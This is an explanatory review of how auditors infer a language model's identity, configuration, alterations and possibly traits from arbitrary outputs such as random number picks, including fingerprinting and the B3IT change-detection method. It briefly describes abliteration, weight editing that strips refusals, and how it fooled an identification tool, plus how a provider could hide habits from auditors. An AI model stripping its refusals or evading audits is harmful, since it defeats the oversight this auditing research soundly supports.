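# Reading Hidden Dispositions from a Language Model's Arbitrary Outputs

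## What counts as a content-free output and what could be read from it

A content-free output is a language model's output whose details should not matter to the task. For example, if a user asks for a random number or the name of a minor character in a story, many answers would do equally well. Yet language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give a few of those answers far more often than the rest, and the most frequent answers differ between models. Researchers have used these patterns to identify which model a commercial service uses and whether anyone has altered it. Some have also tried to infer a model's dispositions (or traits), which are stable tendencies such as a political lean or a readiness to deceive. All of this work uses probes, which are fixed questions or tasks that an auditor sets to learn something about the model beyond the answer itself.

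The simplest probe is to ask a model for a random number from 1 to 100. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this with six chat models, using 200 separate calls for each. If every number were equally likely, each would appear about twice in 200 calls.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers | Different numbers seen |
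|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |

Even GPT-5.4, whose answers were clearly the most varied of the six models, picked its favourite number eleven times as often as uniform random choice would. Forbidding a model's favourite doesn't make its choices much more random. When told not to pick 42, GPT-4o always complied, but it picked 37 in 52% of its answers.

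### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Ordinary software outside the network then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token by lot. A token with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

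where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Only the gaps between logits matter. Suppose two tokens are in play and one leads by 2. At temperature 1 the leader wins 88% of the draws, at temperature 0.5 it wins 98%, and at temperature 2 it wins 73%. At temperature 0 the software skips the lottery and always takes the leader.

A number can take several tokens. If a model writes 17 as a 1 followed by a 7, the probability of 17 is the product of the probabilities of writing a 1, of following it with a 7, and of then stopping. Without the last factor, some of the probability of 17 would count towards the answer 1. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this calculation to get the probability of every integer from the logits of 18 families of small open models, with no sampling error.

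The randomness comes from the sampling step, and the network only sets the probabilities. For a uniform pick from 1 to 100, it would have to give all hundred answers almost exactly equal probability. The words "at random" in a request don't guarantee this, because they are just more input text. They can only change the logits, and not necessarily in the right direction. Jang and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, which requires a logit gap of about 0.85. The gap was 6.5 without the instruction and 14.75 with it. A gap of 14.75 means odds of roughly 2.5 million to one, and the model answered A in all 200 calls. Restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the commercial interface stops at 2. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, also found strong biases in number picks at very high temperatures.

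When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out the probabilities in a single answer, it got them almost exactly right, so misunderstanding does not explain the failure. Having the model work through a sampling procedure step by step also failed, because the procedure starts from a random number and the model's choice of that number was itself biased.

A model's picks also depend on whether it gives them one at a time or in a list. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, taking 1,000 values for each. When each value was requested separately, ten of the eleven models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When a model wrote all 1,000 values in one answer, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions. A model writing a list can see its earlier values and compensate for them, so lists and separate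 answers are different measurements, and an auditor should not compare them.

Ansari advises anyone who needs real randomness to take it from an external generator and give the result to the model. But the model's failure to be random is useful to an auditor.

### What loads the dice

A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result, a base model, picks up whatever number habits that text contains. Fine-tuning then turns the base model into an assistant by further training on examples and feedback. Ansari's comparison of 15 base models with their fine-tuned versions shows that fine-tuning changes these habits substantially. For picks from 1 to 30, he measured total variation distance from uniform, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. It rose in all 15 pairs. In Google's gemma-3-4b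 it went from 0.135 to 0.966, where the largest possible value is 0.967. The base model's favourite was also a poor guide to the fine-tuned model's favourite. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, with 18% of the probability, and the fine-tuned version put 99% on 15.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had already reported that fine-tuned models are less random than base models and choose 7 especially often. Jang and colleagues tracked the change through each stage of fine-tuning in OLMo-2, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Its average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 before fine-tuning and 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after each of the three stages. Extra pretraining had no such effect on another model, Qwen2.5, so the cause seems to be the kind of training rather than the amount.

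A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before the user's message, can change a model's favourite output without changing its weights, because every logit depends on the preceding text. Temperature then widens or narrows the gaps between the logits. Numerical precision occasionally matters too. Ansari ran identical weights on two machines with different hardware, software and number formats, always taking the top-scoring token, and the machines agreed in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, the top scores were so close that rounding determined which token ranked first.

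All of these settings can shift the answers. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) defines an "instance" as a model together with its exact weights, system prompt, temperature and numerical precision, and tells instances apart by the random sequences they write. Earlier work on identification mostly defined a model by its original weights and deliberately ignored the settings. The definition of an instance doesn't cover the hidden reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. A number given after a page of reasoning comes from a different process than a number given immediately. In *One Token Is Enough*, a census of one-word answers from 165 commercially served models, Bruckner (2026) left out every model whose reasoning he could not switch off.

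An auditor who sees only the text of the answers has black-box access. White-box access adds the weights and internal activations, so a researcher can intervene on a choice as well as observe it. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for numbers from 1 to 40 in wordings they had not used before. Switching off one selected neuron raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77%, so an arbitrary choice can depend on a single neuron. The paper leaves open where the model's natural favourite came from.

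### Four kinds of arbitrary choice

In practice, a detail counts as content-free if replacing it with another valid one would give the user no grounds for complaint. Four kinds of output pass this test, some more clearly than others.

Random picks are the clearest content-free outputs because the user has said outright that no answer is better than another. When the pick is a number in a range, anyone can also list the valid answers and check them. Huang and Liu chose number picks for this reason, and they state the principle behind the whole field, which is that equally valid answers need not be equally probable.

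A tie-break is a choice between options of equal merit, such as two software tools that do the same job. It is content-free only if the options really are equal. Huang and Liu point out that in practical tasks the alternatives can differ in usefulness, familiarity or presentation, so a model that keeps choosing one programming language may be exercising judgement. An auditor who wants a real tie has to construct one, and also has to swap the order of the options in case the model tends to pick whichever comes first.

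Names are content-free in the sense that changing them doesn't alter a story's plot or how a program works. But a character's name can suggest a sex, a nationality and a generation, so a skew in names might reflect an arbitrary habit or a stereotype, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

Formatting choices, such as whether to use bullet points or paragraphs, whether to add headings and how to order items, don't change the facts in an answer. But readers care about layout, and a developer may have deliberately trained for a certain look. The position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question is closer to content-free. Zhao and colleagues instructed models to spread the right answers evenly over A, B, C and D, and the models still heavily favoured some positions.

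### Four things an auditor might want to know

The easiest question to answer is which model produced the output. The auditor needs samples from the candidate models and a way to measure which one the unknown model resembles.

Answering "How is it configured?" requires finer references, taken from the same weights under different system prompts, temperatures and precisions. The differences between them are smaller, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

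An auditor may want to know about a model's history, including whether it has changed and what it was trained on. To detect a change, the auditor compares today's answers with last month's from the same service. Tracing training data is harder, because two models can share a habit through a common ancestor, similar data or coincidence.

The question "What is it disposed to do?" differs in kind from the rest. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time, and Llama 3.3 gave 53 in 89% of its answers. An auditor who knows that the unknown model is one of these two can tell which from a handful of answers. The number 47 itself has no bearing on whether a model will help someone forge a prescription. An auditor who has already tested both models for that can look up the result, but the knowledge about behaviour then comes from the earlier test, and the number is only used to identify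 the model.

The file can also be out of date if someone has altered the model. Abliteration is a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Richardeau and colleagues gave such edited models to LLMmap, an earlier identification tool, which generally identified them as the originals. LLMmap's designers had built it to name the underlying model despite alterations, but a regulator who relied on that answer would have credited an unsafe model with a safe model's test results. Richardeau and colleagues' own method, which they compare to a licence plate, confuses the two less often. Even so, identifying a model correctly reveals nothing about its safety unless someone has tested that model.

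To read a disposition directly from arbitrary outputs, a researcher would need models that differ in little besides that disposition, and a pattern in their outputs that distinguishes them and also works on models not used to find it. Such a link is conceivable, since in subliminal learning a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait. But showing that an observer could identify the trait from such data would require separate evidence.

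### Measuring resemblance

Most of the comparisons come down to a distance between two distributions of answers. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$, take their average $M$ and compute

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

Suppose one model answers "heads" to every request for a coin flip and another splits evenly between heads and tails. The average of their distributions is 75% heads and 25% tails. The two sums are 0.415 and 0.208, and adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.31. Two models with identical distributions score 0. A model that always picks 47 and one that always picks 53 score 1, the maximum, because their answers never overlap.

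Two samples from the same model rarely match exactly, so an auditor checking a claimed identity has to set a threshold and accept the claim when the distance between samples falls below it. Suppose there are 10 genuine trials, which compare a model with itself, and 100 impostor trials, which compare it with other models. A threshold of 0.1 wrongly rejects 3 genuine trials and wrongly accepts 2 impostors. A threshold of 0.3 rejects no genuine trials but accepts 25 impostors. At 0.2, the test rejects 1 of the 10 genuine trials and accepts 10 of the 100 impostors. Both error rates are then 10%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate. It summarises a test in one number, but it can make the test seem more reliable than it is in use. If 10 of 1,000 services have swapped their model, a test with both error rates at 10% would detect 9 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the services that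 haven't.

Identification, where nobody has claimed an identity in advance, comes in two forms. In the closed-set form, the target is one of the known candidates. If three candidates favour 42, 47 and 53 respectively, a target that keeps answering 53 must be the third, and even a blind guess would be right a third of the time. In the open-set form, the target may be none of the candidates. If it is a fourth, unknown model that also favours 53, a closed-set method will name the wrong model with complete confidence, whereas a good open-set method should report no match. Services update their models without notice, so auditors mostly face the open-set form, which Richardeau and colleagues found much harder and still regard as unsolved.

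### Fingerprints and watermarks

All of these habits are fingerprints, meaning patterns that distinguish one model's outputs from another's without anyone having planted them. A watermark is planted deliberately. A developer might make the sampling software favour a secret list of words, or train the model to give a particular reply to a secret phrase, and later look for the mark to show where a text or a model came from. Bruckner notes that such schemes serve the model's owner and that an outside customer who doubts a supplier can't use them. A fingerprint requires no cooperation from the developer and works on models released before anyone thought of looking for one. But because nobody designed it, it may not be unique or last. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash come from rival companies and both favour 42, so an auditor with only that number could easily mistake one for the other, and the next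 round of fine-tuning may change either model's preference.

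## What models choose when asked to choose at random

A model's favourite number helps an auditor only if it stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different prompt language, and only if most other models favour a different one. Researchers have measured both since 2023. The earliest work was meant to help people produce synthetic data with language models, so it tested whether repeated answers would follow a requested distribution.

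Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, collected 510 numbers between 0 and 1 from ChatGPT-4 and 200 from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Neither set was close to uniform. Their main experiments used Meta's LLaMA base models, in four sizes, and Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest, with up to ten example numbers from the true distribution in the prompt. With enough examples, the largest base models came fairly close to uniform, while fine-tuning increased the error. Every model struggled to beat a randomly generated baseline on a harder task, which was to write sentences from a toy grammar with fixed odds for each word.

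In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues studied binary sequences, and Harrison compared models with people. Van Koevering and Kleinberg tested coin flips in several popular models and found that some departed markedly from chance.

### Favourite numbers by language and temperature

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* is the broadest survey of single picks. Coronado-Blázquez gave six models the prompt "Give me a random number between 1 and X", where X was 5, 10 or 100. He tested it in seven languages and at six temperatures, with 100 separate calls for each combination, making 75,600 calls in all.

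Models usually chose 3 when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, and 7 when the range was 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Microsoft's Phi-4 chose 7 about 80% of the time. For 1 to 100, the most popular choices were 37, 42, 47 and 73. Four of the six models never chose a number below 20 or above 90, and at the lowest temperature Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave the same number throughout a run. At temperature 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave eight different numbers in 100 calls, and a run of 1,000 calls added only two more.

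Some models' choices depended heavily on the prompt language. At temperature 2.0, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in 100% of calls in English, 92% in Hindi, 80% in Russian, 57% in French, 54% in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian. An auditor therefore can't compare reference answers collected in English with answers in Japanese.

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 hardly changed Mistral 7B's answers, but GPT-4o-mini's answers in Chinese went from one number to six different numbers. At 2.0, GPT-4o-mini also added nonsense text after the number in 10–15% of calls. Google's Gemini app gave different results from the Gemini API, and Coronado-Blázquez could not determine why.

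One of the six models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, it could go through as many as 40 candidates. Its reasoning often included a Python program that it could not run, and sometimes an invented birthday or phone number. The final answer frequently differed from the number it had settled on in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's answers were somewhat more varied than those of most of the models, but still far from uniform.

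The range an auditor asks a model to choose from affects how much the auditor can learn from its favourite number. Ansari identified the top-scoring number in 16 base models and in 33 tests of fine-tuned models. He tested most of the fine-tuned models in two prompt formats.

| Range | Commonest favourite, fine-tuned | Commonest favourite, base |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 (30 of 33 tests) | 3 (13 of 16 models) |
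| 1–10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 7 (11 of 16) |
| 1–20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 15 (5 of 16) |
| 1–30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 17 (6 of 16) |
| 1–100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 50 (4 of 16) |

Nearly every fine-tuned model favours 7 when picking a number from 1 to 10, so that answer barely helps identify a model. Picks from 1 to 100 distinguish models much better. Any list of "the numbers AI picks" in that range also depends heavily on which models are sampled. In Ansari's 33 tests, 47 was the favourite only twice and 37 only once.

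### Coins, letters, servers and coats

The habit extends beyond whole numbers. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a coin flip 200 times, it answered heads in 85% of calls. It chose G in 47% of calls when asked for a random letter, and its random decimals between 0 and 1 clustered around 0.55. They also asked it to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time. It answered 1 in every call, so it kept to the two allowed numbers but ignored the even split.

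In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave recent Gemini models a task in which an attacker can exploit predictable choices. The model is told to play a guard who inspects one of four servers, A to D, with equal probability. An attacker who has studied the guard's habits attacks the server that the guard inspects least. If the guard chose uniformly, the attack would succeed 75% of the time. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never chose A or D, so an attack would succeed 99.9% of the time. The attack's success rate was the same for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 96.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

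Gu and colleagues also found that the order of the options can matter more than the options themselves. Asked to choose uniformly from "left, right, up, down, fire", models tended to choose "up". When the order was "up, down, left, right, fire", they favoured "left" and "right". "Up" was third in the first list, and "left" was third in the second. An auditor who always lists options in the same order could easily conclude that a model prefers a particular word when it actually prefers the third position.

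Zhao and colleagues looked for the same biases in longer text. They had six models write 1,000 separate descriptions of a person in a coat, and specified the distributions of sex, ethnicity, height and coat colour. All seven colours should have been equally common, but Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green and GPT-OSS-120B made 54% of them red. Heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 cm, but the models' standard deviations ranged from 0.9 to 5.6 cm. A request like this could be useful to an auditor because it looks much less like a test than a request for a random number does.

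### Lists look more random than they are

A list of numbers written in one answer usually covers the range better than numbers given in separate answers, but the order of the list has its own patterns.

People who invent random sequences tend to avoid repeats, and fine-tuned models do too. West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 and four fine-tuned versions of it for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Ten random picks from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one list in 650 has none. The base model most often produced lists with three repeats, while all the fine-tuned versions, at both sizes tested, most often produced lists with none.

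Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 values and found that it wrote them in nearly the same order every time. Its coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. The totals matched the requested distribution well because the model in effect laid out values in the right proportions instead of choosing each one independently. Gu and colleagues found that some lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the same pattern every ten values. They also found that the first values of a list were biased across repeated runs, presumably because the model had few or no earlier values to balance.

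In Zhao and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, the error in lists fell at first as the lists got longer, then rose steadily beyond 1,000 values.

Renda and colleagues got more even numbers from separate requests than from lists, while Zhao and colleagues found the opposite. This is probably because Renda and colleagues mostly used base models and showed them example numbers. Base models already give fairly even numbers in separate requests, so there is less unevenness for a list to correct than with a fine-tuned model.

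*Do LLMs Play Dice?*, a 2025 paper by Jia Gu and colleagues, also gets conflicting descriptions. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, cite it as evidence that models understand a distribution but struggle to sample from it. Zhao and colleagues take it to suggest that models can approximate the target distribution, but object that each test used only 100 values, all from one answer. Sample size could explain much of the difference. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time gives about 55 heads in 100 flips, which is a common result for a fair coin too. In 1,000 flips it gives about 550, and a fair coin would give that many or more in only about one in a thousand runs of 1,000 flips.

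### Where the favourites come from

Researchers have proposed three main causes for models' uneven choices when asked to choose at random: human habits in the training text, fine-tuning that narrows the range of outputs, and the way a model splits numbers into tokens. Only fine-tuning has direct experimental support.

The argument that models pick up human habits rests on the similarity between their choices and people's. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka pooled studies in which 1,770 people had to name a number from 0 to 9, and 28.4% chose 7. They suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, rejecting 0 and 1 as endpoints, 5 as the midpoint, and then even numbers and multiples of 3, which leaves only 7.

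Ansari compared this account with his models and found a partial match:

- Fine-tuned models almost never chose the endpoints. Base models chose them too, but only 30–60% as often as an average number inside the range.
- Fine-tuned models leaned towards odd numbers, but consistently only between 1 and 100, where 27 of 33 tests showed it.
- Models did not generally avoid midpoints. Between 1 and 5, the midpoint was their favourite.
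- Fine-tuned models avoided round numbers, which Kubovy and Psotka's account does not predict. Between 1 and 30, base models gave 10 and 20 slightly more than a fair share of probability, and fine-tuned models gave them 6% of a fair share.

Avoiding round numbers may be a human habit after all. Coronado-Blázquez cites an informal online survey of 200,000 people in which multiples of ten were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. He also argues that models can't simply be repeating the most common numbers in their training text, because they would then often answer 1, and they almost never do. He concludes that they have learned how people choose numbers. That is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because none of these surveys searched the training data for examples of people picking numbers and compared those picks with the model's.

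Besides comparing models before and after fine-tuning, Jang and colleagues calculated how fine-tuning had changed each weight in a model, then added different amounts of that change to the base model while keeping the prompt fixed. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. The pattern was the same for OLMo-2. Because only the weights differed, this is strong evidence that fine-tuning itself narrows the models' choices.

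Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, is often suspected of causing this narrowing but can't fully explain it. Jang and colleagues found the same narrowing in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe fine-tuning it without that step. They suggest that training which rewards a single best answer teaches a model to repeat that answer, but they did not test this.

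Fine-tuning explains how strongly a model favours a number better than it explains which number the model favours. In the small ranges, base models already lean towards 3 and 7. In the larger ranges, nobody has yet explained why fine-tuning leads models to favour one number over another.

No survey tests tokenisation directly, but a base model and its fine-tuned version normally split text in the same way, so tokenisation alone can't explain why one is nearly uniform and the other isn't. It also doesn't determine which number a model favours. In Huang and Liu's tests on numbers from 1 to 30, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.79, while the larger Qwen3-8B from the same family was split almost evenly between 15 and 17. Models are also biased when choosing coin flips and coat colours, so the problem isn't confined to digits. Tokenisation may still influence which number a model favours, since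 a model that writes digits separately has to choose the first before the second.

### Attempts to make the choices more even

So far, instructions have mostly failed to make models choose evenly. If they worked, a company could hide its model's habits by adding one line to the system prompt. Jang and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o about its bias, showing it examples and having it reason step by step, among other corrections. With a plain request, its average distance from the target was 0.52, and the best correction reduced this only to 0.43. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10 on models they could run themselves. The answers still failed the statistical tests, and many no longer followed the requested format.

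In string-seeded prompting, the model first writes a random-looking string and then calculates its choice from it, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which each model wrote 1,000 such strings of 16 characters. Every model used some characters more often than others. According to the paper, any method that uses the strings directly as seeds will inherit this bias.

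Uneven characters don't necessarily ruin the result, however. If each of the 16 characters independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code, the chance that their sum is odd is within a millionth of 50%. The method fails if the model keeps writing similar strings or gets the arithmetic wrong. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues asked models to invent a starting number for a random number generator, the models kept favouring certain numbers. Jang and colleagues found that on two of their five tasks, GPT-4o usually wrote down a random number as instructed and then ignored it when choosing its answer.

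In verbalized rejection sampling, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce bias in coin flips, a program outside the model proposes random values and the model accepts or rejects each one. If the model accepts each value with the right probability, the accepted values follow the target distribution. The proposals are random, but the decision to accept them still depends on the model.

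*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) adapts Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that repeatedly redraws one value based on the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the values this produced were closer to the target than values requested separately, and showed weaker patterns than values requested in a single list. Bias from fine-tuning still affected the results.

The most reliable remedy is to supply the randomness from outside the model. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked the model to convert it into a choice. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for a bell curve. Letting a model run code can also work, but only if the code produces new random numbers on each run. Gemini models wrote a correct program, but their answers repeated because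 the environment that ran it appeared to restart from the same seed each time. An auditor might have mistaken this repetition for a habit of the model. It largely stopped when the prompt asked the model to take the seed from the clock, although Gemini 2.5 did not always do this.

These results leave the probe usable for now, because an auditor who sends a plain request will still see the model's own habits. A company that wanted to hide them could detect requests for random numbers and answer them with ordinary software. But a perfectly even spread of answers would look suspicious, and it would be harder to intercept every arbitrary choice in a story or an image description.

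Rewording the question is a more ordinary risk. On five open-ended survey questions, Jang and colleagues found that paraphrasing usually made the answers considerably more varied, while changing the spacing and punctuation made almost no difference. An auditor should therefore keep the wording fixed and remember that a service may rewrite prompts before they reach the model.

### From a favourite number to a trait

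Repeated sampling can show that a model has a stable bias under a particular prompt and that other models have different biases, whether or not those biases mean anything. The differences are large enough that Meng and colleagues could identify the right model out of 51 from a single list of 294 numbers about 93% of the time.

In Zhao and colleagues' coat descriptions, Llama 4 Scout made 97% of the people female and GPT-4o made 75% of them male, although the prompt asked for a nearly even split. These figures don't establish an attitude towards men and women, because the strength of a bias doesn't indicate whether it reflects anything broader. Llama 3.3 had a stronger bias about coat colour than about sex, making 96% of the coats green and 68% of the people female. Whatever its cause, the skew towards one sex could still do harm in a set of training images.

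*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) tries to connect random picks with other behaviour. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and a grader that favours certain numbers may give those scores too often. The paper's method measures the grader's number preferences by asking it for random scores, then uses the result to correct its grades. The method can also put the grading instructions before the request, because the preferences may change with the task. Even if the correction works well, it would link a preference for a number only to the use of that number elsewhere, not to a trait such as dishonesty.

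## Why tie-breaking choices expose small changes in a model

A model is hard to distinguish from a slightly altered copy by asking each to pick a number, because both will usually pick the same number most often. An auditor can detect a small alteration by collecting more answers, but may need hundreds of thousands of them. Fewer answers are needed on prompts where the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost exactly tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

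### How many answers it takes to separate two models

Suppose an auditor knows that an unknown model is either A, which answers 42 with probability 0.4, or B, which answers 42 with probability 0.2. Each 42 doubles the odds in favour of A, because A is twice as likely to give it. Any other answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. If the model is in fact A, the natural logarithm of the odds rises on average by

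$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.8}\approx 0.105$$

with each answer. Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Odds of 100 to 1 have a logarithm of about 4.6, so an auditor who starts from even odds needs about 4.6/0.105, or 44, answers. If the model is B, the average is 0.092 and the auditor needs about 50.

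Luck can change the result a lot. Model A should answer 42 about 18 times in 44. If it does so 20 times, the odds reach about 1,000 to 1, but with 15 they are only 8 to 1. Asking until the odds pass a chosen level is therefore better than stopping after a fixed number of answers.

The number of answers the auditor needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the two probabilities. If B answered 42 with probability 0.39 instead of 0.2, the auditor would need about 22,000 answers.

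### Why a near-tie magnifies a small change

When only two tokens are in play and one leads by a logit gap of $d$, the leader's probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}.$$

The table shows the effect of a model update that widens the gap by 0.01. The last column gives the average number of answers an auditor would need to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the update has happened.

| Gap before the update | Temperature | Leader's probability before | Leader's probability after | Answers needed |
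|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5025 | 368,000 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8808 | 0.8818 | 880,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 1 | too many to collect |

Lowering the temperature makes a tied prompt thousands of times more informative. It makes a prompt less informative when one token leads by a wide margin, because the runner-up then almost never appears, before or after the update.

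The tie can be approximate, but the gap has to be small compared with the temperature. With a gap of 0.001, both tokens appear about equally often at temperature 0.01. At temperature 0.0001, the higher-scoring token is drawn more than 99.99% of the time.

Exact ties between logits happen almost entirely because computers store them with limited precision. Services commonly run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so logits of 20.01 and 20.05 would both become 20.

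Rounding can also make the numerical results for identical requests differ slightly. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different total. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that this noise is eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, a more precise 16-bit format.

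The noise affects close calls much more than clear ones. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts repeatedly alongside different batches. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) had TinyLlama, a small model, solve 100 maths problems in both 16-bit formats, always taking the top-scoring token. The two formats produced different text for 59 problems, and in 30 of those the top two logits were exactly tied where the texts diverged. In a comparison group of problems where the text agreed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 5.9.

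### The phase-transition theorem

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, proved a general version of this result. They describe a model by its list of weights, $\theta$, and a small change as a move from $\theta$ to $\theta+\varepsilon h$, where $h$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ its size. A matrix $J_z$ records how strongly each logit responds to each weight, so $J_z h$ gives the rate at which each logit moves. How easily one answer can reveal the change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

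$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^\top J_z^\top\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z\,h,\qquad \Sigma(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top.$$

$p$ is the list of token probabilities at temperature $T$. The signal is the shift in those probabilities, and the noise comes from drawing tokens at random. The formula is $1/T^2$ times the variance in how fast the logits change, with each token weighted by its probability. If a change raises every logit equally, this variance is zero and the change is undetectable.

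Chauvin and colleagues showed that, for small changes, this ratio alone determines how well the best possible test can perform. The Kullback-Leibler divergence per answer is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$, so doubling $\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)$ halves the number of answers needed.

With two tokens, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)g^2/T^2$, where $g$ is the rate at which the gap between the tokens changes. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 while $1/T^2$ grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one leads by $d$, $p(1-p)$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-d/T}$, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows.

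The theorem extends this to any number of tokens. Let $k$ be the number of tokens that share the highest logit. As $T\to 0$:

- if $k=1$, then $\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)\to 0$;
- if $k\ge 2$, then $\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)\to\infty$, unless the change moves all the tied logits equally.

The exception hardly matters, because almost every possible direction of change moves the tied logits by different amounts. Chauvin and colleagues call the result a phase transition, the physics term for an abrupt change such as water freezing. They call a prompt a border input if its top logits are tied or, in practice, nearly tied. The proof covers only the first token of an answer and assumes a change small enough for a linear approximation, so the method also needed testing on real models.

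### Finding border inputs and testing them

The practical method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), monitors an endpoint, which is a commercial address where a provider serves a named model. The auditor first finds border inputs and records how the endpoint answers them, then sends them again and looks for a difference in the answers.

An auditor can find border inputs without access to the logits. The auditor sends very short prompts, usually a single token, three times each at the lowest available temperature, and keeps any prompt that produces more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, both will appear within three tries 75% of the time. A fourth try would be worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the prompts were border inputs. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to get a reference distribution.

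In the simplest version of the second stage, the auditor raises an alarm if any token appears in only one of the two sets of answers. A small change normally breaks the tie, so one of the tied tokens disappears. But a token can also be missing by chance. If the auditor collects only three new answers from an intact two-way tie, all three will be the same a quarter of the time. With five border inputs, the auditor would get at least one false alarm in 76% of checks. Collecting ten answers per input would reduce each input's false-alarm rate to about 0.2%.

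Chauvin and colleagues used a less strict score in their experiments. For each of five border inputs, they measured the total variation distance between three new answers and the reference, then averaged the five distances. If a two-way tie is intact and even, the distance is 0.25 on average. If the tie has collapsed to one token, the distance is 0.5. Five intact ties average 0.5 only if each produces three identical answers, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks. However, real ties are not always even, and a change to the model may not break all five.

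Chauvin and colleagues proved that when a two-way tie collapses to one token, the false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test using $n$ answers from before the change and $n$ from after must add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$. The simple version of the test comes within a constant factor of this limit, so a cleverer test could reduce the combined error by at most that factor.

### Tests on deliberately altered models

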